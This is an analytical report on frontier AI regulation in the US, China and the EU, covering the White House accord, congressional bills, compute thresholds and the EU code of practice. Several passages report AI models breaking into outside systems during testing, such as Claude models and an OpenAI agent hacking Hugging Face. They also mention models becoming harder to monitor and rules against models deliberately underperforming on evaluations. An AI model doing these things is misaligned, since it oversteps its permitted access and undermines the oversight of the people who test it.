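At federal level, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the text.

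Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. The AI company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor makes its own assessment. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all three.

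The accord contained no dates, so in December the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines with the companies. The companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

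The companies themselves will apparently write these standards. The White House has not given the job to an agency or a standards body, and the word "internal" suggests that each company will have its own standards. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices, but set no date for finishing them. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the result as continued self-regulation.

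The timetable is fast, but companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards the auditors will check against are due. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. An auditor could also confirm that a company meets its own minimum without assessing whether that minimum is high enough.

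The task force might eventually provide an outside benchmark. The charter it adopted on 15 October gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, but it did not discuss new rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reporting of incidents, but the accord creates no legal duty to report them.

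### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would turn such promises into law, but Congress has passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much technical detail the government would write and who would test the models.

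| Bill | Technical requirements | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An evaluation system, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Conditions for a licence | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |

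The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a system of broad principles with private assessors. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that lawmakers should not try to write perfect, permanent rules. He wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. But competition could encourage developers to choose a lenient verifier, a risk that already exists with Europe's notified bodies.

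The SAFE AI Act would give the most power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest bill but criticise the 18-month delay before most of it would take effect.

That delay leaves little time to write standards, though it may be long for the public. The European Commission took longer to produce its NIS2 requirements, even though it could adapt existing standards, while CAISI would have to set pass marks for models that may not exist yet. The draft partly allows for this difficulty, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, before the detailed standards were ready.

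### How the seven assumptions have held up

The first two assumptions, about unfamiliar risks and immature safety practices, have proved largely correct. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. A detailed rule from 2024 would probably have required more testing of dangerous capabilities, but might have included little on containing the model during the tests. The signatories of the accord were still working on minimum standards for their controls at the end of 2026.

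However, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the American think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. California could therefore turn that practice into a fairly specific duty.

The assumption that developers are the best innovators seems more plausible for safeguards than for tests. Only a developer can change how it trains its model, but outsiders can invent ways to test it. In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute released Inspect, a free software tool for evaluating models, which companies and other governments can use. Regulators therefore need not wait for developers to propose detailed testing rules.

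Developers' incentives remain a problem even at companies that campaign for regulation. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), who favours strong regulation, argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Although a lobbying draft does not show that a company neglects safety in its own work, it suggests that regulators should not expect developers to interpret a broad duty in the public's favour. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could support either principles or rules, since a company that can exploit a vague principle may also follow a rule's wording and ignore its purpose.

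A lack of expertise still constrains regulators in the United States. Commenting on a proposal to require an assessment before each release, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that, since there are about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry.

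The approach depends most on the assumption that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write rules. The Snap case and the tests of Claude support part of this assumption, because outsiders found real weaknesses without a detailed standard. But finding a weakness is easier than deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If jailbreaks succeed in 2% of attempts, a regulator needs some idea of a tolerable rate before it can approve or reject the model, and by then it has begun to write a rule. The FTC ran into this problem with LabMD when it had to tell the company what to do. SB 53 does not require officials to judge the quality of a framework, so it provides almost no evidence on whether they could.

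Finally, the largest developers can certainly afford uncertainty about what a rule requires. Kaplow's reasoning also favours a broad duty here, since it would apply to only a handful of companies. But a company that can afford uncertainty won't necessarily choose the safer interpretation. When the wording of its own framework was unclear, OpenAI chose the reading that let it release GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards. The assumption that developers can afford uncertainty would also become weaker if Congress extended the duties to smaller companies. The 2026 federal draft would cover frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, a tenth of the threshold for California's heaviest duties.

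### China's numerical tests

China added detailed rules much sooner. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and required providers of services open to the public to keep illegal content out of their output. Services that could influence public opinion also needed a security assessment. In February 2024 a national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document on how providers should carry out the assessment, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003).

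TC260 brings together government institutes, universities and technology companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which enforces the measures. TC260 also prepared the national standard on the subject, GB/T 45654-2025, which the authorities issued in April 2025, 14 months after the technical document. The standard took effect that November and keeps the document's list of 31 risks and its main numerical tests.

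| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

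A provider must also reject a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. A provider cannot meet the standard by making its model refuse everything, because such a model would pass the second-to-last test in the table but fail the last one.

China's numerical thresholds give companies much more certainty than SB 53 does, but the test is less strict than the numbers suggest. A model can answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass. The provider also draws the questions from a bank that it compiles itself, so it could favour questions that its model handles well. The European specification for COVID-19 tests dealt with the same problem by controlling the samples as well as the score. Chinese officials can partly make up for these weaknesses by asking their own questions, and the Financial Times reported in 2024 that they were doing so.

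The Chinese tests also serve a different purpose from the American laws. The first group of risks on the list concerns "core socialist values" and includes content that calls for the overthrow of the state. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial secrets and personal rights. A high score therefore partly measures successful censorship, and is little evidence of whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

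The Chinese method filled the gap effectively. The committee issued a usable text quickly, then put its main content through the slower procedure for national standards, which included a public consultation in 2024. Companies that had built their tests around the first document did not have to start again. Both texts are formally voluntary, but a provider that needs the regulator's approval has a strong reason to follow them. This arrangement would be harder to copy in the EU, where the standards bodies are independent of the Commission.

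### Compute thresholds

Even a government that prefers broad duties needs a precise rule about who must obey them. For frontier AI, legislators based this rule on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and more compute has generally produced more capable models.

| Threshold | What it triggers | Who can change it |
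|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations, EU AI Act | A presumption that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk, with duties to evaluate it, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| 10^26 operations, California's SB 53 | Reports before release and on incidents; for large developers, a safety framework as well | The state legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
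| 10^26 operations, New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties from January 2027 | The state legislature |

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. It also said that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in capability, and that public estimates of its training compute had usually been too high.

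SB 53 does not treat a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic therefore did not have to publish the law's pre-release report for its models below that threshold, though it publishes safety reports on its models anyway. The duty to report critical incidents does not cover those models either. A developer that has trained at least one larger model still needs a safety framework, but it has to cover only the models above the threshold. A competitor that has never trained such a model would have no duties under the law.

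The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably still covers many of these models, although Anthropic did not say how many exceeded 10^25. The EU's code of practice sets out how providers of models above the threshold can meet their duties. The threshold is less decisive than California's, because the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as test results or number of users, and a provider can argue that a model above it poses no such risk.

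A hypothetical example shows how quickly a threshold can become outdated. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to achieve, and better methods cut that amount to a third each year. After one year, a model with the capability needs about 6.7 × 10^25 operations and falls below California's threshold. After three years, it needs about 7.4 × 10^24 and falls below the EU's too. Meanwhile, cheaper computing may push ordinary models above the lower threshold, so a fixed number can cover too many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

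The Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act, which lets it amend certain parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council vetoes the change. This should be faster than passing a new law. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also use 10^23 operations as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose, and the Commission can change that number on its own authority.

California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. The legislature could lower the threshold, but that would also cover less capable models from other developers and might work for only a year or two. If it instead defined frontier models by what they can do, the state would need to find someone to write an agreed test of dangerous capabilities.

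## 2024–2026: The European code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models, but Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations. Its duties took effect on 2 August 2025, about a year after the Act entered into force. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had still not requested a standard for these models by October 2026.

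A harmonised standard could not have been ready by August 2025, so legislators told the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to have a code of practice ready by 2 May 2025. If the code was not finished by August, or the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules instead.

Under the Act, every provider must document its models and have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds safety and security duties for providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most advanced ones.

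### Nine months of drafting

The Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. HackerOne, a security company that commented on the drafts, reports in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that there were 13 chairs and vice-chairs and more than 1,000 other contributors. One working group covered transparency and copyright, and three covered systemic risk. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, had co-written the 2024 paper that advised governments to start with principles and add rules later.

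The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they collected comments through a survey, working-group meetings and workshops for model providers. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the May deadline and 23 days before the duties began. This left companies little time to prepare, but the Commission could not fine them until a year after the duties began.

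CEN and CENELEC, by contrast, missed a 23-month deadline for the high-risk standards. The code's chairs had an easier task in some ways, because they wrote mainly for a few large companies and could leave many technical choices to those companies. They also decided which comments to accept, without needing a consensus. This saved time but gave much influence to a small group chosen by the Commission.

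### What changed between drafts

The chairs strengthened the copyright chapter late in the process. *The final general purpose AI code of practice*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, notes that they replaced promises to make "best efforts" with unqualified commitments.

The chairs narrowed the part on systemic risk. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess, but the third draft made it optional. In the final text, signatories must consider discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but these are not on the compulsory list. The chairs also reduced the safety commitments from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final text, partly by merging them.

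Some critics thought the code did too little, and others thought it demanded too much. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes a letter from a group of lawmakers, including Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, who thought the code narrowed the scope of the Act. They also complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, had already objected in April 2025 that the workshops gave providers privileged access. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, said the final text was too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, but acknowledged that the chairs had streamlined the safety measures.

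The complaint about access matters more for the code's legitimacy. The chairs needed to talk to providers, who know their models best, but there was less reason to show providers a final text before showing it to the legislators who had written the law. The complaint does not show that providers got what they wanted, and the copyright changes suggest that they sometimes did not.

### The safety and security chapter

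The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce risks. It must review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on it. For each model, it then goes through the following steps:

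1. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks and write scenarios of how each could cause harm.
2. **Analyse them.** The signatory evaluates the model, gathers outside information such as incident records, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".
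3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** The signatory compares the results with criteria it has set in its framework.
4. **Reduce them if necessary.** It can add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model, and must then repeat the assessment.
5. **Report to the AI Office.** By the time of release, it must normally submit a report with its reasons for going ahead, its test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

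The evaluation rules are meant to prevent a company from underestimating what its model can do. Testers have to get as much out of the model as a plausible attacker could, and guard against the model deliberately performing badly. They should have access to a version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 working days enough for most evaluations.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One applies if the company searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is sensible while there are few evaluators, but it could weaken outside testing for the risks that require rare expertise.

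The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that went through the whole process, or one released before the code was published, provided there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This resembles the FDA's practice of comparing new devices with those on sale before 1976. The code is stricter, because the new model must not score materially higher on relevant tests or create a materially different risk. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the skipped work.

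After release, the signatory monitors the model and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. These deadlines run from when the signatory learns that its model was involved. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

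### How much one commitment settles

The fourth commitment, on acceptable risk, determines whether a company can release its model, and it gives the company more discretion than any other part of the code.

| What the code settles | What the company decides |
|---|---|
| The company must set measurable risk tiers, based on capabilities, for each of the four compulsory risks | Which capabilities to measure, and with which test |
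| At least one tier must be above the model's current level | The score at which each tier begins |
| The company must include a safety margin | The size of the margin |
| It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable | How the tiers and safeguards add up to that finding |

Two companies could both follow the code and still treat the same model differently. Suppose one company tests its model on 100 simulated attacks on office networks. Its framework requires special safeguards, such as giving access only to vetted security researchers, once a model succeeds in 60 of them. The company subtracts a safety margin of 10, so the safeguards apply from 50. The model succeeds in 45, and the company releases it to everyone. A rival whose safeguards apply from 40 would have to restrict the same model.

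The margin may also be too small. Even if the 100 simulations are typical of real attacks, a score of 45 could reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 55%. The code requires the margin to account for such uncertainty but gives no formula. By contrast, the Commission's specifications for HIV tests set both the number of samples and the required score.

The company must justify its tiers and margin to the AI Office. If it raised the tier from 60 to 70 after seeing a worrying result, it would have to record the reason and give the office the new framework within five working days. Unlike California's authorities under SB 53, the AI Office can also judge whether the framework is good enough. However, the company doesn't need the office's approval before releasing a model, and the office may receive the report on the day the model goes on sale.

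Other parts of the code are more precise. Companies generally have to protect unreleased models against attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The eighth commitment, on responsibility within the company, describes an arrangement that is presumed to satisfy one of its measures. For example, the board's risk committee might oversee the work while an executive who is not in charge of products monitors it. The presumption does not extend to compliance with the Act.

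### What a signatory gains

Under the Act, providers may rely on the code to show that they meet their duties until a harmonised standard is available. This does not give them a presumption of conformity, and Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office can therefore find that a company followed the code but still broke the law, without first having to rebut a presumption.

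Signing still has practical advantages. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. The Commission must also take into account commitments made under a code when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show by other adequate means that it meets them.

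The original Act let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, a phrase the Act did not define. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* removed this power in July 2026. In recital 41, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, legislators reasoned that the Commission should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary. They saw no need for formal approval because codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity.

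This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the Commission could have given a code more weight by approving it. The change also removed a vote by a committee of member states. The Commission must now publish its own assessment of whether a code is adequate. It must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, where member states are represented, but the board cannot block the assessment.

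The amendment kept the Commission's separate power to write common rules for general-purpose models if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate, so the Commission would have to reverse that assessment before using this power. Legislators also kept a similar power for the codes on labelling AI-generated content.

### Who signed

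By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed either. The code can thus provide a common benchmark for most leading Western developers, but the AI Office needs another way to assess Meta and the Chinese developers.

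The safety chapter applies to far fewer companies than the 21 that signed, because many of them do not make models with systemic risk. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the Act's compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and wanted the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced ones.

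By early December 2026, the Commission had not published an assessment of how well signatories comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Outside evaluators provide some of this verification, but the company chooses them.

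Verification requires staff, and in 2025 the chairs supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the existing staff but worried that urgent deadlines left nobody to follow developments in frontier AI. The 2026 amendment requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, without setting a number.

### The first inquiries

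The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

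The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Although the code is voluntary, the AI Office is therefore using it as a checklist for all providers. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

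Some of these questions became urgent over the summer when, during testing, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. The code has commitments on security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the first requests to leading developers covered all three.

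In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could start that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

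The main legal difficulty is the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told the press in October that they doubted the Act covered incidents during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might instead treat such incidents as failures of risk assessment. The exemption would be a weaker defence if the company was already selling the model involved.

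The code seems clearer on this point, since signatories agree to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, and if the Act does not apply to internal tests, a promise in the code cannot change that. If the Act does apply, the promise could still matter, because the AI Office could ask whether a signatory considered loss of control in its framework, what its outside evaluators found, and whether it reported the breach within five days.

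The inquiries may also show whether the code is specific enough to enforce. If the Commission wants to order changes, it may, like the FTC in *LabMD*, have to specify how a company should contain its agents. The code offers limited guidance on this. Its security appendix lists isolated test environments, known as sandboxes, but their stated purpose is to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. The appendix does not set out how to prevent a model from attacking someone else's computers.

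### Keeping the code current

The chairs expected the text to become outdated, so in July 2025 they asked the Commission to set up regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They thought these reviews could be less thorough than the original drafting. In the meantime, they wanted the AI Office to issue guidance on new developments.

The Commission's page on the code still showed the July 2025 text in September 2026. Parts of the code can adapt without an amendment because signatories must use "state of the art" methods and keep their frameworks up to date. A better way to test models for cyberattack skills would therefore become relevant as soon as leading researchers adopted it. But a company and the AI Office may disagree about when a method has become the state of the art.

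Officials have added explanations to the code instead of changing its text. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* provided a legal analysis of the eighth commitment and a detailed checklist. This commitment was already more precise than most, so the less precise ones probably need similar explanation.

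The AI Office can issue guidance quickly, and signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with it. But if the office used guidance to add a substantial new duty, such as a minimum standard for isolating agents, it would bypass the public drafting process that gave the code much of its legitimacy. A short formal review would be a better way to add such a duty, and the summer's incidents are a reason for the Commission to start one before the two years are up.

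## 2025–2026: The European Union postpones its high-risk AI rules

By November 2025, CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines for the AI Act's standards, and the first duties for high-risk systems were less than nine months away. The Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone these duties. The EU adopted it as Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun.

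The original Act set two start dates for high-risk systems. Systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring and exam marking, had to comply from 2 August 2026. Systems that serve as safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and toys, had to comply from 2 August 2027.

### A start date that depended on readiness

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed tying both dates to the availability of tools that help firms comply. The duties would apply to listed uses six months after the Commission adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, and to products 12 months after it. If the Commission made no decision, or decided too late, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

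The measures could include harmonised standards, common specifications or guidelines. The proposal did not define "adequate", so the Commission could have started the six months based on its own guidelines, before the standards were finished. The Commission would also have made a single decision for all the requirements, although the standards were likely to be finished one at a time. If a standard on quality management was ready but one on accuracy was not, the Commission would have had to judge whether that was enough.

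Under the condition, the duties could start before the final dates but not after them. For a hiring tool, a Commission decision after 2 June 2027 would have had no effect, because the final date would have arrived before the six months ended. The duties would start on the final date even if no standard was ready, so the proposal did not guarantee that firms would have one to follow.

### Why legislators fixed the dates

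SME United, which represents small firms, considered it necessary to link the start of the duties to standards and guidance, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). The European Economic and Social Committee also supported the link. Two telecommunications associations wanted a longer delay, with the duties starting one year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, the technology association that had criticised the code of practice, asked for fixed dates instead and suggested 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

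The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. It favoured fixed deadlines, as did the responsible committees in Parliament, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The full Parliament also backed fixed deadlines on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions. Lawmakers wanted predictability and legal certainty, according to Parliament's press release, reproduced by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

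Europe's data-protection authorities had raised the same concern in January. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion, the two bodies questioned whether a moveable deadline would undermine legal certainty, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

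The concern was reasonable, because Kilian and colleagues had estimated that firms needed at least twelve months to prepare once the standards were published, and the proposal would have given makers of listed systems six months' notice. To be ready in time, a firm would probably have had to start work before the Commission's decision set the date.

Legal certainty explains why legislators wanted fixed dates, but not why they chose such late ones. They could have fixed a date in mid-2027, but they kept only the latest dates in the proposal, as CCIA Europe had suggested. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the data-protection authorities had accepted that some of the reasons for delay were "at least partially objective", but had invited legislators to consider keeping the original date for certain duties, such as those on transparency, and to make any delay as short as possible.

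Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

### One hiring tool under three timetables

The company that sells CV-screening software would have had to comply from a different date under each version of the law. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026, so the table gives the date for the proposal as if they all arrived on 1 December.

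| Version of the law | Start of the duties for a hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 |
| Proposal, if the Commission confirmed the standards the same day | 1 June 2027 |
| Proposal, if the Commission took four months to check and confirm them | 1 October 2027 |
| Final law | 2 December 2027 |

The final law gives the company 16 months more than the original Act did, and makers of regulated products 12 months more. Under the proposal, the rules would have applied to the hiring tool two to six months earlier than under the final law if the standards had arrived on time. The standards were still unfinished in late October 2026, so the Commission could have started the rules early only by relying on guidance or common specifications.

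### The exemption for systems already on sale

The start date matters because the AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on sale when the duties begin. These systems have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The exemption covers an entire type and model of system. The European Parliament and Council explain in the amendment that if a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling others of the same design without additional certification. If the CV-screening company launches a new tool in November 2027 and sells it to a single employer, it can sell the same tool to hundreds more in 2028 and 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original Act, a tool launched in November 2027 would have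 had to comply from its first sale.

The postponement permanently affects some products, as the data-protection authorities pointed out, according to Inside Privacy's legal commentary *European data protection authorities issue joint opinion*. In 2021, the authorities had objected to exempting systems already on the market.

Suppose, for illustration, that companies launch 100 new hiring tools a year in Europe. The 16-month delay would then add about 133 tools to the exempt group. If a fifth of the tools that are still exempt change significantly each year, and so lose their exemption, about 68 of the 133 would remain exempt in December 2030, three years after the duties begin.

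The real number depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act's recitals equate this with a "substantial modification", broadly a change that the provider had not planned for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A new colour scheme would not qualify, but replacing the language model that ranks the candidates probably would, since it could change the tool's accuracy for every group of applicants. A company might therefore keep an old model to preserve its exemption, even if a newer one made fewer mistakes. The FDA designed its change control plans partly to avoid this problem in medical devices.

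### The guidance that was meant to help

Guidance from the Commission could have made up for some of the missing standards, but much of it was also late. In the July 2026 amendment, legislators gave the delay in "alternative guidance" as one reason for postponing the duties.

The Commission's guidance had been more timely for the parts of the Act that started earlier. It published guidelines on prohibited AI practices in February 2025, two days after the prohibitions took effect, and guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025, two weeks before the duties for those models began. Neither set of guidelines specifies how accurate a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, has to be.

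| Guidance for high-risk systems | Original deadline | What happened | Deadline in the amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | 2 August 2025 | The Commission published a draft in September 2025 and was still preparing the guidance that November | Unchanged |
| Deciding which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | The Commission missed the deadline | Unchanged |
| Monitoring a system after sale | 2 February 2026, as a binding template | Legislators replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template | 2 September 2027 |
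| Combining the AI Act with product laws | None | Legislators added it in 2026 | 1 August 2027 |
| Meeting the requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and so on | None | The Commission was preparing it in November 2025 | None |

The guidelines on classification were the most urgent because a company has to know whether its system is high-risk before it can plan anything else. A program that ranks job applicants is clearly high-risk, but one that only puts CVs into a common format might not be, since the Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks. Without the guidelines and their practical examples, the company that makes the formatting program could spend money on duties it did not have, or wrongly conclude that it had none. In March 2026 one of the lawmakers leading the file in Parliament said that companies needed "clarity on whether they are high risk or not", as quoted in the European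 Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. When legislators postponed the high-risk rules, they made an exception for the Commission's duty to publish these guidelines, so the missed deadline remains in the Act.

In November 2025 the Commission listed 12 sets of guidance it was preparing. Besides those in the table, they included guidance on substantial modification, the division of responsibility between suppliers, and simplified quality management for small firms. The guidance on substantial modification would help companies work out when they lose the exemption for existing products.

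The guidance now due in 2027 will be of limited use to the CV-screening company. The guidelines due on 1 August will explain how to combine the AI Act with laws on products such as toys and lifts, which do not apply to the company. The guidance on monitoring is relevant, but it is due only three months before the company's duties start. The company most needs the guidance on accuracy, data and human oversight, for which the Act sets no date. Legislators wrote only that the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time".

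The Commission has already objected to two of its new deadlines, both in August 2027, saying it was "deeply concerned" in a statement printed in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The first is for the guidance on product laws, which the Commission argued could be less reliable if it is due a full year before the product duties begin. The second is for legal acts that exempt products from parts of the AI Act where another law already gives equal protection. The Commission would prefer to do this continually as overlaps appear, and feared that a single deadline would make it a one-time exercise.

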